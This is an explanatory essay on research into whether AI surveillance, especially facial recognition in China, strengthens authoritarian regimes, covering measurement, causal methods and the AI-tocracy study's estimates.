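# How much AI strengthens authoritarian control, according to studies of digital repression

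## What would count as AI strengthening an authoritarian regime

Digital repression is a state's use of digital technology to watch, censor, deter or punish political opposition. It includes blocked websites, internet shutdowns and spyware on journalists' phones. Surveillance AI, a newer form, is software that automatically identifies people or flags behaviour from images, messages or records. Researchers have studied facial recognition most, which compares a face on camera with a database of known faces. Many writers argue that such software makes dictatorships more stable, and some predict that it could make them permanent.

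Scholars define "digital repression" differently. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) applies the term to any use of new technology to repress citizens and keep political control. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) reserves it for repression aimed at devices and platforms, such as blocking a website. It classes cameras and data analysis separately, as ways for a ruler to know what people are doing or planning, which it places before steering behaviour or shaping beliefs. The narrower definition is a useful reminder that a camera supplies information, which somebody usually still has to act on.

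### Regimes and how they fall

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, define a regime as the basic rules, formal and informal, that determine which group can supply leaders and who influences policy. They count a regime as autocratic, or authoritarian, if its leader took power other than through reasonably fair and competitive elections, or won such an election and then changed the rules to limit competition. They also include countries that hold elections but where the army bars popular parties or dictates important policies. The regime ends when an opponent wins an election and takes office, when force removes the ruling group and a different one takes over, or when insiders change the rules enough that a different group can supply the leaders.

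On this definition, a regime often survives the death of its dictator. After extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same circle and the regime continued. The fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 ended a regime, but another autocracy replaced it. Geddes and colleagues calculate that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought a change of regime, and that more than half of regime breakdowns led to a new autocracy. The median regime in their data lasted 14 years, while the median stretch of autocracy, measured with the widely used Polity scores, lasted 28. A claim that AI makes dictatorship last longer could therefore refer to the ruler, the regime or the unbroken stretch of undemocratic government.

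Survival also varies greatly by regime type. In a dominant-party regime, a ruling party controls policy and appointments; in a military regime the officer corps does, in a monarchy a royal family, and in a personalist regime one man whom neither party nor army can restrain. Military regimes failed at a rate of about 13% a year and monarchies at about 2%. A party state with many cameras and a poorly equipped junta would therefore differ in lifespan even if they had the same technology.

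Researchers disagree even on how to count regimes. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, set a lower threshold for what counts as a new regime than Geddes and colleagues do. They find 925 regimes in the same countries and years for which Geddes and colleagues have 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes. For example, Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the Pahlavi shahs as one regime, while Djuve, Knutsen and Wig divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953.

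Authoritarian regimes fall to mass protests, coups, elite splits, lost elections, invasions and insurgencies. These routes overlap. An elite split usually enters the data as a coup or a rule change by insiders, and a lost election may follow months of demonstrations. Frantz and colleagues report that coups removed roughly a third of the regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests removed 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups accounted for about 9%, and protests and elections for 23% each. This shift is the main reason research on digital repression concentrates on protest, but that focus calls for caution because most regimes still fell in other ways.

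Rulers' own errors matter too. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, reviewed every democratization since 1800 and concluded that in more than two thirds of them, incumbents brought about democracy by mistake while trying to prevent it. Surveillance might have saved some of those rulers if they lacked information, but more of it would probably have made no difference if they had the information and misjudged it.

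### From liberation to repression

For most of the internet's early life, people expected it to weaken authoritarian regimes. In March 2000, arguing for permanent normal trade relations with China, Bill Clinton (2000) predicted in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* that "liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem" and likened Chinese efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. But *Internet and State Control in Authoritarian Regimes* (Kalathil and Boas, 2001) showed that China and Cuba were both containing the internet's political effects. China spread access quickly while filtering and monitoring it, and Cuba rationed access centrally. Kalathil and Boas extended this work to eight countries in *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*. Their main objection was to "black-box" reasoning, in which people asserted that the internet would bring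 down dictators but rarely specified how.

Ten years after Clinton's speech, optimism about the internet was still respectable but more cautious. In *Liberation Technology*, Diamond (2010) described how the online newspaper Malaysiakini broke the Malaysian government's hold on news, and how Chinese citizens used the web to force the closure of migrant detention centres. He also warned that China, Belarus and Iran had become skilled at filtering the internet and identifying dissenters. Optimism peaked soon afterwards, when protesters organised partly through social media helped bring down long-ruling leaders in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen.

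By the end of that decade, the conventional wisdom had reversed. In *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, Feldstein (2019) called AI a "game-changer" for autocrats, pointing to facial recognition that checks live images against huge databases and to algorithms that search social media for signs of opposition. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, he and Joshi (2026) reported that the average country's score for digital repression had risen from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and attributed much of the rise to AI. They also credited digital tools with helping to unseat a powerful incumbent in Hungary and force out leaders in Nepal and Bangladesh. The old complaint about black boxes now applies to the pessimists too, because a rising score shows that governments are repressing more by digital means, but not whether this makes them any safer.

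### The ladder of outcomes

To open the box, it helps to separate five outcomes that tend to run together in public debate:

1. A government buys a surveillance system.
2. The system works.
3. The police catch more opponents.
4. Protest falls.
5. The regime lasts longer.

Different claims about AI strengthening an authoritarian regime require different evidence. Published government contracts can show that a government bought a system. Accuracy tests and accounts of daily use help show whether the system works, and arrest or court records help show whether the police catch more people. To measure protest, researchers count unrest events in datasets built from news or social media. To study regime survival, they need the dates on which regimes fell.

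AI surveillance can fail to strengthen a regime at several stages, as a hypothetical city shows. Suppose its police sign a contract for 1,000 facial recognition cameras. If half are never connected to the watch list, the contract overstates what the police can do. If all of them work but the watch list contains only thieves and debtors, the system catches no additional dissidents. Once dissidents are added, the police may arrest 40 organisers a year instead of 20, but the arrests could anger the organisers' neighbours and lead to more demonstrations. Even if demonstrations fall by half, a group of generals who never took part in them could remove the president two years later.

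Surveillance cameras may reduce protest without increasing arrests. People who believe they are being watched may stay at home even if half the cameras are broken. A study that finds no effect on arrests has therefore not ruled out an effect on protest.

How much a government represses digitally can also differ from how much it is able to. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2026) scores countries separately on digital repression and on the capacity for it. Frantz and colleagues also separate the two, and found that democracies repress less than their capacity would allow, while dictatorships repress more than theirs would suggest, often with crude methods such as shutting down the internet.

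The same study found much stronger evidence that digital repression reduces protest than that it helps regimes survive. It measured digital repression with an index of six expert ratings, covering the censorship, monitoring and shutdown of social media, the filtering and shutdown of the internet, and the promotion of state-controlled alternatives. When a dictatorship's score rose by one unit, its chance of seeing any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, against a baseline of 58%. Regimes with higher scores were also less likely to collapse than regimes with lower ones, by about 1.3 percentage points a year against a baseline of 3.7%, but this result lost statistical significance under some other methods. In comparisons of the same regime over time, the effect on collapse was close to zero.

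Digital repression could still affect regime survival, since the sample contained only 41 collapses, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. But this finding means that a measured fall in protest cannot be treated as a measured gain in survival. None of the six ratings concerns facial recognition, so applying the protest result to cameras would require further evidence.

### Why more cameras can go with more protest

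The central difficulty in all this research is that governments buy surveillance where they expect trouble. Economists call this reverse causation, because the expected outcome drives the supposed cause. For example, a hypothetical restless city would have 20 protests a year without cameras. Officials install 1,000 cameras, which prevent five protests and reduce the number to 15. Officials in a quiet city install 100 cameras, and it has 5 protests, the same number it would have had without them. Someone who simply compares the two cities would see that the first has ten times the cameras and three times the protests, and might wrongly conclude that cameras cause unrest.

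The problem can also arise from measurement. Experts rating Tunisia for 2011 recorded a large drop in digital repression because protesters had overthrown the government early that year. An analysis that compared protests and repression in the same year would mistake the low score for a cause of the uprising. Frantz and colleagues address this by pairing each year's protests with the previous year's repression. This puts the events in the right order, but it doesn't account for police who expect protests and buy cameras the year before.

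Researchers have several better tools, and each rests on an assumption that a reader can examine.

*Fixed effects* are statistical controls that remove lasting differences between places and shocks that affect every place in the same period. In practice, the analyst compares each city with itself over time, so the estimate isn't distorted if one city has always been rebellious or if a recession raised protest everywhere in 2020. But a factory closure that brings both protests and a camera contract to one city in one year can still distort the estimate.

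*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a place that adopted a system with the change in a similar place that did not. If protests fall from 20 to 12 in the city with cameras and from 18 to 15 in the city without, the estimated effect of the cameras is (12 − 20) − (15 − 18) = −5. This estimate depends on the assumption that protests would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the cameras. Analysts usually check whether the two cities followed parallel trends in the years before the cameras were installed. Finding parallel trends supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

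Sometimes a single place adopts a system and no other place resembles it. The analyst can then compare it with a *synthetic control*, a mix of other places with weights chosen to track the real place's past. Suppose the mix for one city is 60% of a city that now has 10 protests and 40% of a city that now has 20. The synthetic control then has 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 protests. If the real city has 9, the estimated effect is again −5. This gap means little unless the mix closely matches the real city over many earlier years.

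An *instrument* is an outside source of variation that affects the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Weather is the standard example, and *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial recognition purchases in China, uses it this way. Rain keeps demonstrators at home, but police have no reason to base their purchases on it. If a run of dry weekends brings a city 4 extra protests, and the city later signs 2 extra camera contracts, the implied effect is half a contract per protest. Researchers can use the data to check whether rain reduces protest, but they have to argue that rain affects purchases only through protest, and critics of such studies tend to challenge that assumption.

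Results from these methods come in different units, such as index points or contracts per head, so researchers often convert them into standard deviations (SDs) to compare effects on outcomes such as protests, arrests and spending. An SD measures how widely a variable usually spreads around its average. In the cross-country study of digital repression, a one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than 1 SD, went with a fall of 0.06 to 0.10 on a compressed count of protests. The SD of that count is 0.77, so the effect is roughly a tenth of an SD. However, the size of an effect in SDs depends on how much the places studied vary. A drop of five protests is large in SDs if cities typically differ by about five protests, but tiny if they differ by fifty.

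### What a quiet street can mean

Even if a study overcomes these problems and shows that the cameras reduced protest, it still has not shown whether people stayed at home, or why.

Cambodia shows how hard it is to tell whether digital repression strengthens a regime. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, thousands of people demonstrated. The government blocked Facebook for a time, closed internet cafés in one province, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor opponents online, and gave itself legal powers over telecommunications firms. Frantz and colleagues count 36 protests in 2014 and one in 2017, and offer the case as an example of digital repression working. It may have contributed to the decline, but the government also used brute force against the protesters, and anger over a stolen election can fade on its own.

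When protest falls under digital surveillance, the explanation most people think of first is fear. People may also be more satisfied, because a government that knows more about its citizens can repair the road or pay the wages they were about to protest over. A regime that prevents protest this way may be more stable than one that relies on fear, since it has removed the grievance. If monitoring lapses, protest should return if people had stayed home out of fear, but not if they were satisfied.

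Protests may also have continued without being recorded. The Cambodian counts come from a dataset that includes only gatherings of 50 people or more. If surveillance makes large crowds too risky and people meet in groups of thirty instead, the count falls to zero even though discontent is unchanged. Censorship can have the same effect on any dataset built from social media, because censors delete the posts that researchers would have used to identify protests. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing two sources that the censors do not control equally well, such as local posts and reports by exile groups. If only the local posts decline, the drop may reflect censorship rather than any effect of the cameras on protest.

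## Measuring surveillance AI and finding out why governments buy it

Datasets can miss surveillance systems as easily as they miss protests. No government publishes a full list of the facial recognition systems it runs, so researchers rely on evidence such as contracts, export deals, expert opinion and photographs of streets. Gaps in this evidence affect what researchers conclude about whether governments buy surveillance AI because people protest.

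### Contracts and trade deals

Most of the evidence on China comes from procurement records, the contracts and tender notices that government agencies publish when they buy something. These records offer more local detail than any other measure. Each one normally gives the buyer, the date and the price, so a researcher can follow one city's purchases from quarter to quarter.

The main weakness of these records is that they show what governments bought but not what they used. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, warns that purchases are "far from an infallible predictor" of what officials install or how well they use it, since local governments run short of time and money and make mistakes. If most of the equipment sat in storage, police work would not change after a purchase, but there is some evidence that it does. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that police departments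 that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of the new recruits took desk jobs, as one would expect if software had taken over some patrol work.

A count of contracts also treats large and small purchases alike. In 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system to cover at least 30 million people, and that contract counts the same as one for a single police station. The main analysis in *AI-tocracy* covers only purchases by prefectures, the level of government below the province. It therefore understates surveillance in Xinjiang, where the state watches the Uyghur minority closely and the provincial government issued almost 40% of the public security contracts that went to facial recognition firms.

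Researchers who compare countries often use lists of trade deals instead. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, assembled such data worldwide and found that autocracies and weak democracies import more surveillance AI than other countries, especially from China and especially after domestic unrest. Trade data show who supplies whom, but they leave out what a country makes for itself. China would look poorly equipped on this measure, because its own firms win most of its contracts. When a country with a strong security industry has many cameras but few recorded imports, the trade data probably understate its surveillance.

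### Country ratings and street photographs

In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) looked for documented evidence that governments use surveillance AI in 176 countries and found it in 75. His index, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists facial recognition in 64 countries, "smart city" platforms in 56 and smart policing systems in 52. One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents and academic work, and accepted blogs and similar pages only when several sources agreed. The index doesn't measure how much surveillance AI a government uses, so a country with one small system counts the same as a country with a national network.

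An index like this reflects how open a country is as well as how much surveillance AI it uses. Feldstein found surveillance AI in 51% of advanced democracies but 37% of closed autocracies. Democracies may use more of it because they are richer, but a free press also makes that use easier to document. He left out Belarus and Turkmenistan because he could not verify hints that they used surveillance AI. An earlier report by others had found Chinese surveillance AI in 18 of 65 countries, and a year later Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65. He took this as a sign of rapid spread, but a more thorough search probably explains a good part of the increase.

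Expert surveys, such as the ratings behind Frantz and colleagues' index of digital repression, can cover practices that leave no written record, and they allow comparisons over many years. But the experts rate whole countries, so their scores cannot show differences between cities. An expert's general opinion of a government may also influence every answer. If scores on unrelated questions all jump after one famous crackdown, that may be a sign of this bias.

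Cameras are visible, so researchers can count them. *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) estimates the number of cameras in 16 large cities, ten of them American, from street-level photographs like those in online maps. Software searches a random sample of images for cameras, and people check every detection. Researchers then adjust the total for cameras the software missed and streets the sample did not cover. For example, if the software finds 60% of the visible cameras and the images cover 5% of the road network, 90 confirmed cameras imply about 90 / (0.6 × 0.05) = 3,000 in the city.

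A conference paper, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, applies this approach to China, using 8.2 million images from 577,637 locations. Such counts exclude equipment that was bought but never installed. But a photograph does not show whether a camera works, whether it belongs to the police or a shopkeeper, or whether facial recognition software processes its images. Both measures may therefore be right if a city's software contracts increase but its number of visible cameras does not.

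### Two ways of counting protest

Measures of protest differ at least as much. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. Beraja and colleagues took from it 9,267 unrest events in China from 2014 to 2020. They count protests, demands (such as for aid or a change of policy) and threats (such as to boycott). By their averages, protests make up a quarter of the events and threats almost half, so many of the events may not have involved people protesting in the streets.

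In *CASM*, short for "collective action from social media", Zhang and Pan (2019) used social media instead. They collected 9.5 million posts from January 2010 to June 2017 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, that contained at least one of 50 words common in reports of protest. Most had nothing to do with protest. For example, hungry people also write that their stomach is protesting. Zhang and Pan therefore used neural networks to examine the text and any pictures, and a second stage to separate posts about real gatherings from posts on similar topics. This left 508,707 posts. They could locate just over half of these, which they grouped by place and date into 136,330 events, where an event needed only three participants.

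In the first half of 2016, CASM has 10,499 events in China and GDELT 299. Yet CASM includes only about 56% of the events in GDELT. The two datasets also cover different grievances, as Zhang and Pan found when they sorted the events of those six months by issue:

| Issue | Share of CASM events | Share of GDELT events |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid wages | 29% | 19% |
| Homes and property | 26% | 0% |
| Rural land | 17% | 4% |
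| Environment | 3% | 15% |
| Ethnic or religious conflict | 0.45% | 40% |

International news agencies cover ethnic conflict heavily. CASM has few events in Tibet and Xinjiang, because Weibo has fewer users there and the state controls the internet more tightly. Researchers who use GDELT therefore learn mainly how officials react to unrest that makes the news, while those who use CASM learn more about how officials react to disputes over wages, homes and land.

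Censorship could bias both sources. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have mostly left reports of local unrest alone, and they found similar numbers of events in an alternative source, Radio Free Asia. Zhang and Pan are less confident about news data and attribute GDELT's low count to China's limits on foreign media. They tested their own source by collecting Weibo posts in January 2018 before censors could delete them. If they had collected the posts after the deletions, they would have missed 67 of the 971 events, or 6.9%. This test cannot detect protests that people were too frightened to post about.

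A bigger problem for CASM is that Weibo lost popularity. The number of events in CASM falls after 2013, but stays roughly level once Zhang and Pan adjust for falling Weibo use. A list that two Chinese activists compiled by hand from several platforms shows protests rising between 2013 and 2016. A researcher who relied on the raw CASM numbers could easily attribute the drop in events to the cameras China was installing in those years. Comparing cities within the same quarter accounts for a nationwide decline in Weibo use, but not for a faster decline in the cities that bought the most cameras.

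Errors in news data can also produce a false link. If reporters arrive and police buy cameras before an international summit, GDELT would record more unrest in the host city and procurement records would show more contracts, even if residents protested no more than before.

### From unrest to contracts

To test whether unrest leads to purchases, Beraja and colleagues combined the GDELT events with 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese governments at all levels issued between 2013 and 2019. They drew up a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition AI and kept the contracts that these firms had won. Of these, 28,023 came from public security buyers, such as police departments, border control units and offices for "stability maintenance". Their first equation compares each prefecture's purchases with its unrest in the previous quarter:

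AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = β Unrestᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is the amount of facial recognition that public security agencies in prefecture i buy in the quarter after t, and Unrestᵢₜ is the number of unrest events there in quarter t. The coefficient β is the object of the exercise, since it gives the change in purchases that follows a change in unrest. The other terms deal with rival explanations:

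- αₜ is the fixed effect for the quarter, which covers shocks common to all prefectures.
- γᵢ is the fixed effect for the prefecture, which covers its lasting traits.
- Xᵢ stands for the prefecture's output, population or government revenue, and δₜ allows the influence of these to change each quarter. Rich prefectures can therefore speed up their purchases in a boom without inflating β.
- εᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained.

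Beraja and colleagues find that when unrest in a prefecture rises by one standard deviation, purchases of surveillance AI rise by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate stays between 0.196 and 0.205 when they change the controls. Its standard error is about 0.045, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The effect is modest when measured in events and contracts. One standard deviation is about 18.5 events a quarter for unrest and about 3.5 contracts for purchases. An estimate of 0.20 therefore means roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18.5 extra events, or one contract for every 27 events. At that rate, the 2.4 events that the average prefecture has each quarter would lead to about 0.09 contracts, or around 5% of the 1.7 it signs.

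These conversions are rough because the article is inconsistent on two points. The outcome is purchases per head in the text but a number of contracts in the note to the results. The article's averages also imply about 19,756 unrest events (a mean of 2.419 across 8,167 prefecture-quarters), more than twice the 9,267 given in the text. Weighting may explain the second discrepancy, but that mismatch makes any statement about contracts per event less certain than the result in standard deviations.

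The timing suggests that officials were reacting to unrest. Purchases are only slightly higher in the quarters before unrest, rise sharply in the quarter after it and then fade. If police had bought the systems because they expected unrest, more of the increase should have come before it. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images that facial recognition needs. A rise of 1 standard deviation (SD) in unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.43 SD in camera purchases, twice the response for facial recognition contracts.

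### Using the weather

Neither the timing nor the fixed effects can rule out a local shock that causes both protests and contracts, so Beraja and colleagues also used weather as an instrument for protests.

The researchers had daily readings of 18 weather variables, including rain, fog, thunder, wind and visibility, from 260 stations. A storm may reduce unrest by keeping people at home, or increase it by causing hardship that makes them angry or by making it harder for police to assemble. With so many variables and combinations, researchers could keep trying until one gave the result they wanted.

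To limit their own discretion, Beraja and colleagues left the choice to LASSO, a form of regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. The penalty pushes the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero, so only variables that improve the prediction enough to outweigh it remain. The candidates were the weather variables, products of these variables with one another, and products of all these with an indicator of whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. The indicator matters because weather makes little difference on a day when nobody is ready to protest. The top predictors that LASSO selected were:

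- thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere
- thunder combined with visibility
- rain combined with air pressure on a day with unrest elsewhere

The researchers then added up the daily predictions for each quarter and estimated how purchases responded to the part of unrest that these predictors explain. The effect was larger, at about 0.38 SD, or 0.35 with the full set of controls. Beraja and colleagues suggest that random errors in the news data may have made the first estimate too low, or that officials may respond more strongly in the places where weather affects unrest most.

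A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that the estimate depends on how the procedure randomly splits the data to choose predictors on one part and apply them to another. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 random splits, the median estimate was 0.241, and the split behind the headline figure ranked at the 87th percentile. With a typical split, about three quarters of the gap between 0.20 and 0.38 disappears. Other versions of the instrument, including one that used only rain, thunder and wind, gave estimates between 0.20 and just under 0.40. The effect is therefore consistently positive, but 0.2 to 0.25 is a safer summary of its size than 0.38.

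Beraja and colleagues also checked the assumption that weather affects purchases only through unrest. They ran LASSO on the weather variables alone, without the indicator for unrest elsewhere, and found none that predicted purchases. This supports the assumption, because if storms led police to buy cameras for some other reason, such as replacing damaged equipment, the weather variables alone should have predicted purchases.

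But weather alone did not strongly predict local unrest either, so the instrument depends heavily on unrest elsewhere, which is not random in the way that weather is. Officials who hear of riots in another province may buy cameras before anyone protests at home. The fixed effects for each quarter remove this reaction if all prefectures share it, but they do not remove a reaction to unrest in a neighbouring prefecture. Neighbouring prefectures tend to have the same weather, so a storm that affects protest in one probably affects it in the next, and some of the purchases credited to local unrest may be a response to unrest nearby. Officials would still be buying because of unrest, though not only unrest in their own prefecture.

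### A second test, and an objection

The political scientist Viola Rothschild tested the same idea in 2024 with different data, using digital surveillance contracts from four provinces and the cities of Beijing and Tianjin, and protests recorded in CASM. She also found that local governments spend more on surveillance in response to large amounts of protest. Violent protests led to significantly more spending, but the subject of the protests made no significant difference.

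Rothschild's result makes it less likely that a quirk of GDELT produced the first result, because GDELT and CASM have very different gaps in coverage. It also fits the incentives of Chinese officials, who can lose a promotion over a serious breakdown of order despite other achievements. But violence is hard to measure from posts. Zhang and Pan class an event as violent if any of its posts contains a word for an armed attack or a physical clash with officials. This rule classes 32% of events as violent and would include clashes that the police started.

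She also objected to how Beraja and colleagues define public security contracts. She argued that many contracts from police departments, border units and urban management offices, perhaps a majority, have nothing to do with surveillance and pay for office supplies, assistants or building work. If police forces spend more on everything after a riot, a count of their contracts would rise without any new surveillance.

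Much of this objection does not apply, because Beraja and colleagues count only police contracts won by one of the 7,837 facial recognition firms on their list. This excludes contracts with stationers or builders, for example. The listed firms won little more than 1% of the three million contracts in the database, including contracts from buyers other than public security.

However, the filter selects contracts by seller, not by product. The list includes hardware manufacturers such as Hikvision, which also sell ordinary cameras. *Securing Authoritarian Capitalism in the Digital Age* (2022), a study of China's security industry, describes a market in which a few large domestic companies dominate public contracts. Some of the 28,023 contracts are therefore likely to be for ordinary video equipment. The estimates are reliable evidence that police buy more from surveillance companies after unrest,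 but weaker evidence that they buy more AI.

The filter can also exclude real surveillance. Ong, Nie and Lee (2026) analysed more than 3,000 procurement documents and found that the Chinese state outsources online surveillance to private companies and to commercial arms of state-owned corporations. The *AI-tocracy* data omit the work of any such contractor that does not make facial recognition, however intrusive that work is.

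Rothschild selects contracts by what the government bought, which avoids both problems, and reaches the same main finding. Both studies still depend on contracts that the government chose to publish. If agencies keep their most sensitive purchases secret after serious unrest, both studies would underestimate the response.

### Other reasons to buy

The rough figure of 5% suggests that unrest accounts for only a small share of purchases, so most of them need another explanation. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* describes local governments buying some of their equipment for a series of projects mandated by Beijing. One of these, Sharp Eyes, distributed 3.1 billion renminbi (about $463 million) between its launch in 2015 and the end of 2017. The fixed effects in the equation control for this money if it reached all prefectures at the same time. If Beijing sent it first to places with recent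 unrest, β measures the central government's reaction as well as the local police's.

Other purchases serve ordinary administration. According to ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*, China's "smart city" programme, which began in 2012, mixes political monitoring with routine policing and traffic management. The same camera can be used to time a traffic light and follow a petitioner, so the contract alone may not show why an official wanted it. Ong and colleagues conclude that officials also outsource online surveillance because the state lacks the skills to do it itself.

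Governments also buy surveillance to watch their own staff. Han Zhang, one of the two researchers behind CASM, led a study of 51,611 Chinese contracts, summarised in the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Many cities employ grid workers, who monitor the households in a small area and mediate disputes. Their superiors could not easily tell whether they had patrolled. Some cities now require them to carry phones that track their location and to upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Zhang argues that this is cheaper than mass surveillance and more acceptable to the public. Monitoring staff also makes surveillance harder to measure, because a city can watch residents more closely by buying a system that monitors only its employees.

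## Whether facial recognition reduces protest in China

Chinese police buy more from facial recognition companies after unrest, so they presumably expect the technology to prevent further unrest. In *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, an article for MIT's news office (Dizikes, 2023), the economist Martin Beraja says that the technology appears to be "effective in chilling unrest". The evidence, an indirect test of how prefectures react to the weather, supports a narrower claim.

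### Why comparing before and after misleads

Beraja and colleagues rule out comparing unrest in a prefecture before and after its police buy facial recognition, because police buy when unrest is high and unrest tends to persist. They estimate the link between one quarter's unrest and the next at 0.30, so a prefecture with 10 more events than usual in one quarter tends to have about 3 more than usual in the next.

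Suppose a prefecture has those 10 extra events, buys a system that does nothing, and has 3 extra events in the next quarter. An analyst who compares the two quarters will see a fall of 7 and attribute it to the software.

Beraja and colleagues instead study the effect of weather, which the police do not choose. They ask if weather that favours unrest leads to less of it in prefectures where the police already have more facial recognition. They measure facial recognition by the AI stock, the number of surveillance AI contracts that a prefecture's public security agencies had accumulated by the previous quarter. Such stocks build up over years. In Xiqiao, a small district of a fairly ordinary Chinese city, ChinaFile found at least six purchases of surveillance equipment between 2006 and 2019. Officials there aimed to install at least 1,400 cameras, and planned 300 with facial recognition in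 a single year.

An analyst could judge flood walls the same way, by comparing the damage one storm does in towns with high walls and towns with low walls, although the towns may differ in other ways.

### The weather test

The equation is:

Unrestᵢₜ = β₁ AIstockᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂ Weatherᵢₜ + β₃ (Weatherᵢₜ × AIstockᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

Unrestᵢₜ is the number of unrest events in prefecture i in quarter t. The last four terms are the same as in the equation for purchases: fixed effects for the quarter and the prefecture, controls for features such as output, and an unexplained remainder. The other terms carry the test:

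- Weatherᵢₜ is the amount of unrest that the prefecture's weather would predict, given whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same days. β₂ is its effect in a prefecture with an average AI stock.
- AIstockᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the stock at the end of the previous quarter. β₁ is the difference that a larger stock makes in average weather.
- β₃ is the change in the effect of weather as the stock grows. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, β₃ should be negative.

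"Favourable" weather need not be fine weather, since thunder and rain can raise the predicted number of events.

Beraja and colleagues express unrest, weather and the AI stock in standard deviations (SDs) from their averages. They estimate the equation with controls for output, population, government revenue or all three. Standard errors are in brackets:

| | Output | Population | Revenue | All three |
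|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable weather (β₂) | 0.918 (0.161) | 0.952 (0.160) | 0.918 (0.161) | 0.951 (0.154) |
| AI stock in average weather (β₁) | −0.0080 (0.0039) | −0.0032 (0.0050) | −0.0079 (0.0038) | −0.0020 (0.0050) |
| Weather × AI stock (β₃) | −0.227 (0.115) | −0.273 (0.131) | −0.226 (0.116) | −0.266 (0.125) |
| Cut in the effect of weather for 1 SD more AI stock | 25% | 29% | 25% | 28% |

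In the table's output column, weather that is 1 SD more favourable is associated with 0.918 SD more unrest in a prefecture with an average AI stock. Where the stock is 1 SD above average, the same weather is associated with 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691 SD more unrest, so the effect of the weather is about a quarter smaller.

This estimate is imprecise. The unrounded β₃ is −0.2265 with a standard error of 0.1153, which gives a 95% interval from about zero to about −0.45, so the true cut could be anything from nothing to about half. With population controls, the interval runs from about −0.02 to −0.53, which just excludes zero. The estimate is negative in every column, but it is hard to tell from these data whether the effect is large or small.

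Beraja and colleagues illustrate the result with a graph that compares prefectures whose stock of public security contracts is 2 standard deviations (SD) above the average with prefectures 2 SD below it. The equation implies that unrest responds almost three times as strongly to the weather in the low group (1.37 against 0.46). But the low group may not exist, because 2 SD below the average may be fewer than zero contracts. For quarterly purchases, which average 1.7 contracts per prefecture with an SD of 3.5, it would be about minus five, and accumulated stocks may be just as uneven.

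### How much total unrest falls

The "cut of a quarter" applies only to the extra unrest that comes with favourable weather, not to all protests. In average weather, the effect on unrest (β₁) is only −0.008 SD. The SD of unrest is about 18.5 events, so 1 SD more AI stock goes with about 0.15 fewer events per prefecture each quarter, a reduction of about 6% from the mean of 2.4. With population controls, the estimate shrinks to 0.06 events and is no longer statistically significant.

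A few large cities probably inflate the SD, which makes it awkward to convert effects into numbers of events. For example, suppose that 99 prefectures average half an event each per quarter and one has 186. The mean is then 2.4 and the SD 18.5, as in the real data, although almost all the prefectures are much closer to the mean than that. An effect of 0.2 SD would mean preventing nearly 4 events, which is impossible in a prefecture that had only one. The regression also gives most weight to the places with the largest swings in unrest, so the 25% cut may be a poor guide to the effect in ordinary prefectures. A compressed count of events, like the one in the cross-country study of digital repression, would reduce the influence of the largest cities.

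AI can greatly reduce the effect of weather on unrest while barely changing total unrest. Suppose the weather in a hypothetical prefecture is a third of an SD less favourable to protest than average in nine quarters out of ten, and 3 SD more favourable in the tenth. According to the equation, 1 SD more AI stock lowers unrest by 0.69 SD in the tenth quarter but raises it by 0.07 SD in each of the other nine. The increases almost cancel the reduction, leaving an average effect of −0.008 SD.

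Facial recognition probably does not cause unrest in quiet quarters. The equation used by Beraja and colleagues predicts an increase of 0.07 SD in unfavourable weather, but they find that it is not statistically significant, and it may come from reverse causation. If police buy AI where they expect unrest, prefectures with large stocks of it will have more unrest in every kind of weather, whatever effect the software has. If this accounts for the whole increase, the true effect is zero in the nine quiet quarters and a slightly larger reduction than estimated in the tenth. The average reduction would then be about 0.075 SD, or 1.4 events a quarter, which is more than half the mean.

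The effect on total unrest could therefore be negligible or substantial. β₁ is the relevant coefficient, but it is subject to the reverse causation that the weather test was meant to avoid. β₃ is better protected against that problem, but it measures only whether unrest increases less when conditions favour it. A regime might care more about that than about the average level of unrest, since a sudden wave of protest is more dangerous than steady, low-level protest. But the evidence does not justify saying that facial recognition has cut protest in China by a quarter.

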